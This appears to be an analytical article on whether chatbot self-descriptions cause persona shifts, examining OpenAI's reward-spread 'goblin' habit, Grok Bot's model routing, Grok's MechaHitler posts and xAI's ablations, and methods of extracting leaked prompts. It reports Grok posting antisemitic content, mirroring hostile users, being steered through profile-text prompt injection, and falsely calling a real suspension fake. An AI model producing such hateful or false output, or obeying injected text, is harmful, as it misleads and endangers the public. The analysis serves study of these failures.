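Some of the evidence for this last point is public. Willison (2026) quoted the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex the day before OpenAI published its audit. They ban talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", which suggests that the model tended to mention these creatures when they weren't relevant.

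Codex still had some persona text. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* shows that its instructions tell the model to match its tone to "your personality", and OpenAI remarked that Codex is quite nerdy. So the Codex case shows that the model didn't need the Nerdy prompt to mention goblins, but not that it would have mentioned them without any self-description.

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the lines in its instructions that ban mentions of goblins. Anyone could use it to run a small ablation, keeping the weights the same and counting how often the model mentions creatures with and without those lines. This would measure the effect of an instruction. Deleting the lines about personality in the same way would come closer to measuring a framing effect.

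### What remains of the framing account

The framing account may still be right about where the goblins started. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces at least occasionally, so the first goblins must have come from something else. A plausible source is the pretraining text, which would have included plenty of nerdy people joking about fantasy creatures. When told to be nerdy and playful, the model may have used some of their vocabulary, which the reward then made more common.

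Testing this would require comparing goblin rates with and without the Nerdy prompt in a model never trained with the Nerdy reward. The written audit doesn't give that comparison. Even if it did, a higher rate with the prompt could come from the instruction to use language playfully rather than from the line about the mentor.

After the training, any effect of the description is harder to interpret. The model had repeatedly earned higher scores for mentioning goblins when that text was in its input, so the text may have come to work as a cue regardless of its meaning. Testing a different description of an equally nerdy mentor would help show whether the goblins came from the character or the cue. They should still appear under the new wording if they came from the character, and mostly disappear if they came from the cue.

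*The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum post about the audit, leaves the character out almost entirely and interprets the episode as evidence for the mechanism behind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, in which a machine told to make paperclips finds an unintended way to satisfy its goal. On this reading, the model had found an easy way to score well on nerdiness. The audit supports this account of the habit's growth more than it supports one based on identity. However, this account does less to explain why the easy way involved goblins and not, say, Star Trek.

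### How a trait leaks beyond its description

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but other conversations also changed because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. When a reply about goblins gets a high score, training adjusts weights that the model also uses to answer a tax question without the Nerdy prompt.

In principle, the model could learn either the narrow rule "mention goblins when the prompt says you are nerdy" or the broad rule "mention goblins". Both earn the same reward in Nerdy training because the prompt is always there. Little pushes the model towards the narrow rule unless some other part of training penalizes goblins in ordinary conversations.

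Reusing the model's outputs then spreads the trait further. In the loop that OpenAI describes, training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive word. The word appears more often in the replies that the model generates during training. Developers use some of those replies for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to use the word. If an example mentions a goblin but no longer includes the Nerdy prompt, the next model learns the habit without the persona description, so the trait can persist after the persona is gone.

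*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning generalizes across contexts, deliberately created a habit of mentioning goblins. To make the training data, the researchers had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer 10,000 user messages from a public dataset. Its instructions were the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an order to always include a goblin. One reply, to a user asking for the time in Perth, mentions "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". The researchers kept only the replies that included a goblin and held back 1,000 prompts for evaluation.

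With data like this, researchers know where the trait came from. They can fine-tune a model on the data and test how far the trained habit spreads by looking for goblins in other contexts. They can't test whether describing a model as nerdy is enough to produce goblins, because the prompt that generated the data explicitly asked for them.

More worryingly, training on a narrow trait may shift the whole character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) discusses models that learned to give wrong answers in one area, such as insecure computer code, and then behaved badly in many others. It attributes this to personas that models pick up from the content they train on. Similarly, the Nerdy reward could have made ChatGPT somewhat nerdier in general, even if people mainly noticed the goblins.

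The goblin audit can't settle this because it counted only creature words. OpenAI also found other animals among the verbal tics, including raccoons and pigeons, so the habit was broader than one word, though mentioning pigeons isn't obviously a nerdy trait. A better check would be whether other traits that the Nerdy prompt asks for, such as enthusiasm for the scientific method, became more common in ordinary conversations along with goblin mentions.

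If they did, a persona shift in the default ChatGPT would have originated in a self-description that was never in default users' prompts. An outsider who extracted the default prompt and found nothing nerdy in it would be wrong to conclude that self-description had played no part in the shift.

### Routing and the case of Grok Bot

A product's character can also change without any retraining or prompt edits if the product starts sending more requests to a different model. Suppose a product uses two models, and jokes appear in 2% of model A's replies and 20% of model B's. If B's share of requests rises from 10% to 60%, the share of replies containing jokes rises from 3.8% to 12.8%.

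In the notation of the previous section, what the public sees is a weighted average:

**Observed rate** = s × Y(w_B, p, c, u) + (1 − s) × Y(w_A, p, c, u)

Here s is the share of requests that go to model B. The observed rate can change because s changed, and companies seldom publish s. Even if only the self-description changed, the result would be only an average of two framing effects, one for each model, and these could have opposite signs.

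Switching between models from one developer is already common, but in October 2026 Elon Musk announced that Grok Bot would use models from other companies. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his post of 7 October, in which he said that SpaceX would use "the best back end model for any given task". Grok Bot is an agent app, launched in August, that does tasks on its own cloud computer. It is made by SpaceXSI, the AI business that Musk has folded into SpaceX. Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Anthropic, a direct competitor. Musk did not say which tasks would go to which outside model.

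Grok Bot is a different product from the Grok chatbot that replies to people on X. The announcement also came more than a year after the MechaHitler posts, so it is not relevant to that episode.

It is less clear what SpaceXSI deployed, and when. Infobae's *Grok Bot abre la puerta a otras IA* (2026) reported on 8 October that the rollout had begun, with simple requests going to small, fast models and complex ones to larger models. Two days later, *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), an article from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that audits news coverage, found the documentary support rather thin. A help article from Cursor, the coding-tool company whose servers handle Grok Bot's requests, described routing to Claude as current practice but was undated. The product's changelog had no entry for the change. The site rated seven of the 13 headlines it checked as supported, five as stretched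 and one as unsupported.

The company's documentation has since become more definite about the arrangement, though not about Claude. According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security*, each request goes either to one of the company's own models or to a third-party model. Customers can't pick the model, the mix can change, and the company doesn't guarantee a fixed set of vendors.

So by November 2026 Grok Bot was documented as able to use rivals' models, and a press report said it had started doing so. There is no public figure for the share of requests those models handle, and no public date for any change in that share. A router that can choose among many models may still choose the same one nearly every time. In the forum thread *Auto router broken, ONLY ever picks Grok 4.5*, a user of Cursor's code editor complained in June 2026 that its automatic router picked Grok 4.5 for every prompt, large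 or small. That was one user's experience with a different product, but it is a reason not to assume that a router with access to Claude is using it.

Customers also seem to have less control than before. An earlier copy of SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* said that large customers had a list of permitted models, though the company did not guarantee that Grok Bot would follow it. The version updated on 12 November says that the list does not govern Grok Bot. Usage reports don't identify the model either, because they record the activity only as Grok Bot usage.

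A single job can involve still more models. In the forum thread *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, a user, HarryMunro, asked about the coding agents that Grok Bot launches and was told that they use the default model in the customer's own Cursor settings unless the customer names another. Part of the work may then come from a model the customer chose and part from one the customer can't identify.

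A change in Grok Bot's manner is therefore easy to misread. If it became more cautious one week, someone might suspect that SpaceXSI had rewritten its description, when in fact more requests had gone to Claude. Users can also cause the change without knowing it. If harder requests go to larger models, as Infobae reported, a person who moves from booking restaurants to analysing contracts may encounter a different persona under the same name.

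## Search results, reply threads and hostile users: Grok in July 2025

xAI blamed Grok's MechaHitler posts on text that its own software had added to the input, not on the model, whereas OpenAI blamed training for its goblins. If xAI is right, the episode looks like a better candidate for a framing effect than either of OpenAI's, because the text changed while the weights stayed the same. However, xAI wrote only part of Grok's input, which complicates that interpretation.

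Anyone on X can question Grok by tagging @grok in a post, and the bot replies in public. The model works from its system prompt, the post, the thread above it and anything it finds by searching X and the web. Other people write nearly all of this material apart from the prompt, and some of them enjoy seeing the bot misbehave.

### From the announcement to the explanations

| Date in 2025 | Event |
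|---|---|
| 4 July | Elon Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| By 6 July | Grok tells users that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and influence its content |
| 6 to 8 July | xAI edits Grok's public system prompt, adding the lines on media bias and politically incorrect claims |
| 7 July, about 11 PM Pacific time | A code change adds old instructions to the bot's input |
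| 8 July | Grok praises Hitler and calls itself MechaHitler |
| 8 July, about 3:13 PM Pacific time | xAI disables the bot |
| Night of 8 July | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt |
| 9 July | Musk says Grok was too compliant, and xAI launches Grok 4 |
| 12 July | xAI publishes its explanation of the posts |
| 15 July | xAI explains why Grok 4 had trouble with its surname |

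The date of the public prompt edit is uncertain. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) places it in the 4 July holiday weekend. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites Lucas Hansen of CivAI, who dated it to Monday 7 July. There may have been more than one edit, since *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Criticised for Antisemitism Rhetoric and Disability Slur* (Jackson, 2025) reports several updates between Sunday 6 July and Tuesday 8 July.

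Grok's replies about Hollywood came first, or nearly first. *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025) reported them on 6 July, a day before the code change that xAI later blamed. A user had asked whether a "particular group" ran Hollywood and injected subversive themes, and Grok answered yes. In June it had told another user that claims of Jewish control were tied to antisemitic myths. Two answers to differently worded questions don't establish a trend, but something may already have been wrong that weekend.

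On 8 July a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. The reply ended, CBS News reported, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." A troll account under that name had called the dead children "future fascists", but NPR found that the account appeared to have nothing to do with the woman in the picture.

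Users asked what the remark about the surname meant, and Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab, posted about the replies with delight. Under Torba's post, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited "to deal with this problem", and Grok chose Hitler. In other replies it called itself MechaHitler, the name of a character in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

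### The prompt edit that outsiders could see

xAI had started publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub after the "white genocide" episode in May. On 8 July people went there to find out what had changed, and they found the new line permitting politically incorrect claims. When xAI deleted it that night, this looked like a confession. One GitHub commenter, whom Jackson quotes, wrote that "those few lines removed turn grok into mechahitler."

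Four days later xAI blamed different text. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that a line quoted in xAI's explanation did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. Outsiders comparing two versions of those prompts had found a real edit, made at about the right time and with wording that seemed to fit, but it was not the change xAI considered responsible.

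The public line also came back. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*, the revised prompt again told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, now on the condition that they were backed by "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". If the line alone had been enough to produce praise for Hitler, that praise should have visibly returned with it. This isn't a clean test, because xAI had changed other parts of the system by then, but it is some evidence that the line wasn't the sole cause.

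The posts stopped when xAI switched the bot off, so their end doesn't help to identify the cause either. Before restoring the bot, xAI removed the old instructions and rebuilt the code around them, in addition to the block on hate speech.

### The three lines that xAI blamed

The full text of xAI's explanation, copied as *groks instructies*, is unusually specific. A change to the code that prepares the bot's input had appended a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired. They stayed active for 16 hours. To find out which of them mattered, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which ones produce a behaviour. It named three lines as "operative":

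| Line | Kind of text |
|---|---|
| "You tell it like it is", and are "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | Describes a character |
| "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." | Tells the bot to mirror the thread |
| "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and don't repeat the post's information | Mixes a character with instructions |

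The character line matters most for self-description. It mentions bluntness and a willingness to offend, so a rude reply is close to following an instruction. It doesn't mention Jews or Hitler, so if it led to the Hitler posts, the model must have inferred what else such a speaker would say. People have this sort of inference in mind when they say a chatbot became its description. However, "not afraid to offend" also gives permission, so the line could have released an existing tendency without changing the model's picture of itself.

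With the mirroring line in its prompt, Grok could be courteous in one thread and vile in another without any change to the prompt or the weights. The line doesn't describe the bot. Someone who collected replies from the second thread would see a persona shift, even though the bot had no persona of its own.

The engagement line is harder to classify. "Just like a human" gives the model someone to imitate without specifying what kind of human. The instruction to be engaging makes that depend on the audience, and what engages a far-right activist's followers may be quite different from what engages people asking about football. xAI said the operative lines had led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances to make its replies engaging.

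The appended text included "You are maximally based and truth seeking AI", the plainest self-description in the set. "Based" is internet slang for someone who states unpopular opinions without caring who objects. Blaze Media's *Grok issues a formal apology* listed this line among the commands that may have led to the posts, but xAI did not include it among the operative lines. xAI also left out a line that described the bot as "extremely skeptical".

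The most explicit label apparently mattered less than the instruction to match the tone of the thread, which weakens the episode as evidence that a label makes the character. The label may still have had some effect. "Maximally based" overlaps a good deal with the line about telling it like it is, so deleting either one might change little while the other remained.

### Why the ablation does not isolate self-description

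Suppose xAI deleted the operative lines one at a time and found that the hateful replies mostly stopped each time. That would show that each line was needed in the presence of the other two. It wouldn't show what the character line did by itself. Here are two invented cases:

| Lines present | Hateful replies, case A | Hateful replies, case B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5% | 5% |
| All but the character line | 1% | 1% |
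| All but the mirroring line | 1% | 1% |
| All but the engagement line | 1% | 1% |
| Character line only | 0% | 1% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The first four rows are the same in both cases, so deleting one line at a time can't distinguish them. In case A the character line has no effect unless another line is also present, while in case B it produces some hateful replies on its own. People who cite Grok as evidence about self-description usually have something like case B in mind, but determining which case is right would require the results in the last two rows.

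xAI may have run those tests. It said that it had conducted "multiple ablations and experiments", but it published no rates, no number of trials and no definition of an undesired reply. It didn't say whether it had removed the lines singly or in combinations. It also didn't say whether the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt was present in the tests, though that line had been live for at least part of the episode and resembles the character line.

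The exact wording of the character line is uncertain. xAI quoted it as "You tell like it is" in its list of appended text and as "You tell it like it is" when naming the instructions it blamed. The missing word probably made no difference to Grok, but anyone trying to repeat the test would want to know which version Grok was given.

xAI checked its repair partly by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, but an unchanged system could also pass that test. If each of 100,000 threads has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a hateful reply, about 100 will get one. If xAI then reruns those 100 threads with the same prompt, most likely none will get another, and the system will seem to have recovered. Some real threads were surely more provocative than others and would have failed repeatedly, so this effect may have been smaller in practice. The remedy is to run the old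 and new prompts side by side on the same threads, many times each, and publish both rates of hateful replies.

Still, the ablation is better evidence than anything outsiders had, because xAI could use the real weights, the full prompt and the original threads. The result also wasn't the most convenient one for xAI, which could have blamed hostile users instead of its own code. But three days after the launch of Grok 4, an accident involving old code was a much less damaging explanation than a fault in the model.

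### Whether training contributed

Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. He argued that a developer who wanted to prevent hate speech would do so in training, or at least run a filter, because one line of a prompt would be an unreliable safeguard.

Messing was speaking before xAI published its explanation, and he was referring to the deleted public line. His argument also assumes that the developer took some care. Other experts were more willing to blame the prompt. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people." The *History Anchors* results suggest that Mahadevan is right about some behaviours.

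xAI's answer was that the code change was "independent of the underlying language model". That tells us where xAI made the change on 7 July. It doesn't tell us whether the same lines would have had the same effect on an earlier version of Grok, and xAI has not explained what it improved on 4 July. Musk had previously said that he would retrain Grok because its training data contained too much "garbage", and had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" material for the purpose. Experts whom The American Prospect (2025) consulted thought that Musk was almost certainly fine-tuning the model, changing its prompt, or both.

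The word "deprecated" also suggests that something besides the instructions contributed. If xAI had retired them, Grok had presumably run on them earlier, and no one has reported that it called itself MechaHitler then. If the instructions were the same, something else must have been different in July, and new weights are an obvious candidate. This is only an inference, because xAI has not said when it last used the instructions or whether it had ever used all of them together.

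The explanation includes the sentence "No other services relying on any xAI Grok LLM were affected." If this means that Grok behaved normally on other xAI services using the same weights, the weights alone could not have caused the posts. But the sentence comes directly after the one about disabling the bot, so it may mean only that the other services stayed online.

The 16-hour code change can't explain the Hollywood replies, and members of Congress had noticed this gap as well. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) asked about the evaluations xAI had carried out before the 4 July update and whether there had been any warning signs. The answers would help explain the replies.

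So Messing was probably wrong if he meant that prompt text played little part. He may well have been right that training played some part, and xAI's explanation doesn't rule this out. If both contributed, xAI's ablation measured only the prompt lines' effect on the July model.

### Users as a cause and as a consequence

Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He later blamed a "system prompt regression" that had allowed people to manipulate it, as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reported. The two statements are compatible, because a prompt that tells a bot to follow the tone of a thread makes it easier for users to steer.

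Some users certainly did steer Grok. The question about which historical figure could "deal with this problem" invited it to name Hitler, and came in the comments under a far-right activist's post. In at least one thread, the name MechaHitler was also in Grok's input before Grok used it. Know Your Meme records a popular post joking that Musk had created MechaHitler, and Grok replied under it several times, using the name for itself.

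Mirroring of this kind also happened outside July. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations with Grok on X between March and early October 2025 for *@GrokSet*. A toxicity classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, about 0.09% of the total. Three annotators read all of the flagged replies to see what had led to each one, and found two common patterns.

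In one pattern, a user asks Grok to play a character. One user asked it to translate a message of sympathy about heavy rain in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words, and Grok complied. In the other pattern, Grok copies the user's tone. One user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water and then swore at Grok, which swore heavily in its reply but gave a sensible account of muscle proteins.

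User-requested personas and mirroring both make it harder to attribute a persona shift to the system prompt. A request to talk like Snoop Dogg acts much like a self-description, but it comes from the user, so the persona can change without any action by the developer. A chatbot can also mirror a user's hostility without being given any description of a persona. If the number of hostile users doubles, the number of hostile replies could double too, even if the system prompt stays the same.

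The dataset can't show how much of this happened during the 16 hours, because xAI had deleted some of the worst posts and Migliarini and colleagues sampled July at about half their usual rate. But there are good reasons to think that users' behaviour changed that week. On 4 July, Musk had told users that they should notice a difference when they asked Grok questions, which practically invited them to test it on politics. xAI said on 12 July that it had disabled the bot on 8 July because of "increased abusive usage".

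The persona shift also helped attract hostile users. Torba's followers came because of what Grok had already written about the Steinberg account. Their questions led to worse replies, and screenshots of those replies brought more people. A prompt that directly caused only a handful of offensive posts could have led to hundreds more through the users those posts attracted.

This complicates any estimate of the prompt's effect. Comparing Grok's replies on 7 July with those on 8 July mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of the crowd. Measuring a framing effect requires holding the users fixed, but that leaves out the crowd the prompt may have helped to create.

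### The posts that nobody asked for

The best objection to Musk's account is that Grok sometimes posted bigoted content without prompting. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that the historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified". He wrote that one of the most widely shared examples came from Grok "with no previous bigoted posting in the thread". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

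The remark about the Steinberg surname seems to be an example of this. The user had asked who was in a screenshot, and users asked about Jewish surnames only after Grok had brought up the subject.

xAI's explanation deals poorly with such posts. It said that the operative lines caused Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. That can't be the full story where the thread contained no hate speech to reinforce. Johnston added that several users had objected in the thread he described, to no effect. A bot that was simply mirroring should have softened when people told it to stop, unless its own earlier replies outweighed theirs.

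These posts are therefore the most promising part of the episode for the view that self-description matters. Mirroring can't easily explain the antisemitism, but the character line might. If people who boast online about offending the politically correct also tend to make remarks about Jewish surnames, Grok could have picked up the surname meme along with the character.

There are other possible explanations, though. The troll account's remark about dead children was written to enrage people. Grok had to reflect the tone of the conversation, so it might have reflected that anger and directed it at a different target, even if the thread contained no bigotry. Grok could also have found the "every damn time" meme by searching X, where it was easy to find, and a screenshot of the thread wouldn't show what the search had retrieved. Or the weights from the 4 July update may have made such remarks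 more likely under any prompt, which would also fit the Hollywood replies.

xAI was in a good position to settle this. It could have taken the original Steinberg question, run it a few thousand times with only the character line added, and counted how often the surname came up. It said nothing about the unprompted posts as a separate group.

### How MechaHitler became a surname

Grok 4 came out on 9 July, when news sites and X were full of posts about MechaHitler. Within days, users of Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, found that it would give its surname as Hitler. TechIssuesToday reported that on 13 July the prompt engineer Riley Goodside posted a recording of it doing so in each of five separate chats.

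xAI's explanation involved no hidden description: the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme.

An earlier Grok's description of itself had become a search result, and a newer Grok took its name from that result. The name could pass between the models without appearing in the newer model's training data or system prompt. Screenshots of Grok 4 Heavy calling itself Hitler then became material for later searches. Someone who saw only the first and last steps might conclude that Grok had a stable Nazi identity that survived the change of model.

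Goodside may have received the same answer in five chats because each one retrieved the same meme through search. If so, the repetition is evidence of consistent search results, not of a settled character. Asking the same question with search turned off would help to separate what the model had retrieved from what it had learned.

xAI responded with a new instruction. The wording, which Willison (2025), in *xAI*, quoted, says that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. It tells the model to represent "the identity you already know, not an externally-defined one". This is an instruction about which self-description to believe. It presupposes that the model has a suitable identity to fall back on, although the trouble had started because it didn't have a surname.

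A related problem gives some of the better evidence for self-description in the July events. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's. Willison reproduced one case by asking which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, and the model looked up Musk's posts before answering "Israel". The system prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4 from xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said.

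The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok gave a longer answer with a range of sources when asked "Who should one" support instead of "Who do you" support. This is roughly what one would expect if the search depended on the model's picture of itself. If so, telling the bot who made it could affect its politics by changing what it retrieved, even if the prompt contained no adjectives describing the bot and no instructions about politics. One test would be to replace xAI's name in the prompt with another company's and see whose opinions the model looked up, though the model may also have learned in training that xAI made Grok.

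Chance also affected the answers. Willison mentioned another user's report that Grok 4 had searched for Grok's own previously reported views instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". As with the surname, earlier outputs had become evidence about what Grok believed. Two people could therefore ask the same model the same question and form opposite ideas of its character.

*Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* reports that, before the launch of Grok 4, Grok answered a question about contact with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein as though it were Musk. The blogger Sean Goedecke was willing to bet that the system prompt contained, or had contained, something like an instruction to respond as Musk would. No such line appears in the text that xAI listed, but that list covers only what the 7 July code change added. Grok could also have searched for Musk's views,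 found his own statements, and copied the "I" along with the facts.

The instruction to distrust outside sources about Grok's identity doesn't stop Grok from posting other people's words under its own name. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that in August 2026 users got Grok to repeat text from their profiles in public replies, including false accusations against Musk and calls for violence. Anyone who saw only a screenshot could have mistaken a user's words for Grok's own attack on Musk. xAI made no formal statement, and the phrase "prompt-injection glitch" came from Grok's own replies.

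## What outsiders see: screenshots, leaked prompts and models' own explanations

Most people who hear that a chatbot has changed hear it through screenshots, and the users who post them choose which replies to show.

Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million replies a day and one in 100,000 is odd, which makes 100 odd replies a day. Normally users post 1% of them, so the public sees one a day. Then one post goes viral, people start looking for more, and users post 50%. The public now sees 50 a day, and the chatbot seems to have changed overnight, although it is behaving as before. The company's usage figures would look normal because traffic hasn't risen.

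Grok's replies on X are especially open to this effect because they are public but few people read them. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues sampled replies from August to November 2025 and found that half had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. An odd reply could easily go unnoticed on an ordinary day. During the "white genocide" episode in May 2025, by contrast, the New York Times journalist Aric Toler wrote that he couldn't stop reading the page that lists Grok's replies, according to VentureBeat.

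Attention alone is still a poor explanation for some episodes. If Grok had been adding remarks about South Africa to its answers about baseball for months, anyone could have found the old replies on X.

### Cropping, retries and fakes

A screenshot rarely shows the whole conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT in 20-turn conversations with another model playing a troubled user. In one conversation, where the user showed signs of mania, a research assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed things down for the first five turns and recommended professional help, but began to escalate rapidly after about turn 7. Screenshots of turns 4 and 12 might seem to show two different personas, even though OpenAI had changed nothing in between.

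A screenshot also leaves out failed attempts. If a question has a 2% chance of getting an outrageous answer, a user who asks it 50 times in new chats has a 64% chance of getting at least one. The user can post that answer alone, and readers will probably assume it came on the first try.

Some screenshots are fake, and anyone can make one by editing the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it. A link to a public post is better evidence, but it stops working if someone deletes the post.

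Asking the chatbot whether a screenshot is genuine doesn't help. In August 2025, a screenshot that appeared to show Grok's account suspended spread on X. *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* (Rizwan, 2025) reported that Grok called the image "a fake" when it came back. But X had suspended the account. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reported that Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error".

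### Counting replies

Finding out whether a behaviour became more frequent requires counting all the replies as well as the odd ones, which journalists seldom do. For example, in May 2025 VentureBeat wrote that Grok was bringing up South Africa in "nearly every thread", while Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, wrote of "dozens of posts".

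These descriptions, from a few dozen replies to "nearly every thread", could differ by a factor of a thousand. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that Grok answered about 62% of such requests over their study. That comes to roughly 630,000 replies a day. Traffic in May was probably lower, because xAI had not yet opened the bot to all users. Even at a tenth of the August level, a few dozen replies would be about one in a thousand, while "nearly every thread" would mean tens of thousands.

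A suitable sample for settling this may already exist. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok between 7 March and 28 May 2025, about 2,000 a day, to study what people use it for. If the sample includes roughly that many from 14 May, searching them for "South Africa" would easily show whether one reply in a thousand mentioned it or nearly all did. The measured share could be too low, though, because the sample excludes exchanges in which either post was no longer available.

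Migliarini and colleagues' GrokSet corpus covers both the May and July episodes. About 400,000 of its 1.1 million posts are replies by Grok, and the 366 flagged replies are 0.09% of those. This is a useful estimate of how often Grok used foul language over seven months, but we can learn very little from it about 8 July.

One reason is that the sample is small. In July, Migliarini and colleagues collected only about 150 conversations for every six hours, so the corpus should contain about 400 from the 16 hours when the code change that xAI blamed was live. If Grok wrote something hateful in one conversation in a thousand, the sample most likely contains no cases. If it did so in one in 20, the sample would gain about 20 cases, which would barely change a seven-month total of 366.

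Deletions make the sample even less reliable. xAI removed some of the worst posts, and users delete posts too. When Mei and colleagues tried to retrieve their sampled replies after 48 hours, they could no longer find 15% of them. In most of the cases they checked by hand, the user's own post was also gone.

The classifier is also a problem. It labelled 150 replies obscene, 117 toxic, 63 insulting and 36 sexually explicit, but none as identity attacks, its category for abuse aimed at groups such as Jews. Grok did post such abuse in July, so either those posts were missing from the corpus or the classifier didn't recognize them. It may well have missed them, because a reply had to score at least 0.9 out of 1 to count as an identity attack but only 0.6 to count as obscene. A classifier that mainly reacts to swearing could also rate Grok's explanation of muscle proteins as more toxic than an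 antisemitic remark about someone's surname, because the remark may contain no slur.

### Leaked prompts

Even a reliable count wouldn't show what the developer had changed. To find out, outsiders often rely on leaked system prompts, which they usually get by prompting the chatbot to recite its instructions.

A model can reproduce its prompt inaccurately or invent text, so people check a leaked prompt by repeating the extraction in new chats and comparing copies from different users. A real prompt should appear in nearly the same words each time, while invented instructions would tend to vary.

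Checking whether several users extract the same prompt can mislead if the chatbot has web search. After a user appeared to extract the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. In that case, several users could get identical copies of the wrong prompt because their chats all found the same page. Repeating the extraction with search turned off would be a better check.

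Sometimes the developer confirms a change. In February 2025, Grok briefly held back sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin acknowledged that an employee had changed the prompt without approval (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, 2025; Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). He also wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

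A line in a prompt can be genuine without having caused the behaviour. The "vibe" line in GPT-4o's prompt was genuine, for example, but OpenAI denied that it had caused the flattery. A leak also doesn't show when the developer added a line, so an old line can look like the cause of a new problem unless someone saved an earlier copy.

### Published prompts

Few companies publish their chatbots' prompts, though doing so ought to solve these problems. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) looked at seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI regularly published prompts for their chatbots. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none for their leading systems. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu release their models' weights, so whoever runs the model chooses the prompt, but DeepSeek and Zhipu did not disclose the prompts for their own hosted services.

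A published prompt may also differ from the one the chatbot receives. Anthropic's published text left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which are part of the model's input and can affect how it behaves. Willison found that xAI employees were updating the public copy by hand, so it could fall behind the live one. He suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

Automatic publication would remove the delay but cover only text that the company stores as part of the prompt. An up-to-date copy of Grok's main prompt might still have omitted the old instructions that xAI blamed in July, because separate code added them.

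### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts because of what happened on Wednesday 14 May 2025. That day Grok kept adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on other subjects. When a baseball podcast asked about the statistics of the shortstop Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave a figure and then discussed attacks on white farmers, 404 Media reported. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, described a similar lecture under a video of a kitten playing with water droplets.

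Grok's replies alone didn't reveal why it talked about South Africa when asked about baseball. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told 404 Media that the system prompt might be responsible, as Matthew Guzdial also suspected, but he gave two other possibilities. One was a faulty round of fine-tuning, which can make a model overuse whatever it has just learned. The other was a method that Anthropic had used in an experiment to make Claude refer constantly to the Golden Gate Bridge.

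xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, getting round the company's review process. The new text "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic." Besides publishing its prompts on GitHub, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

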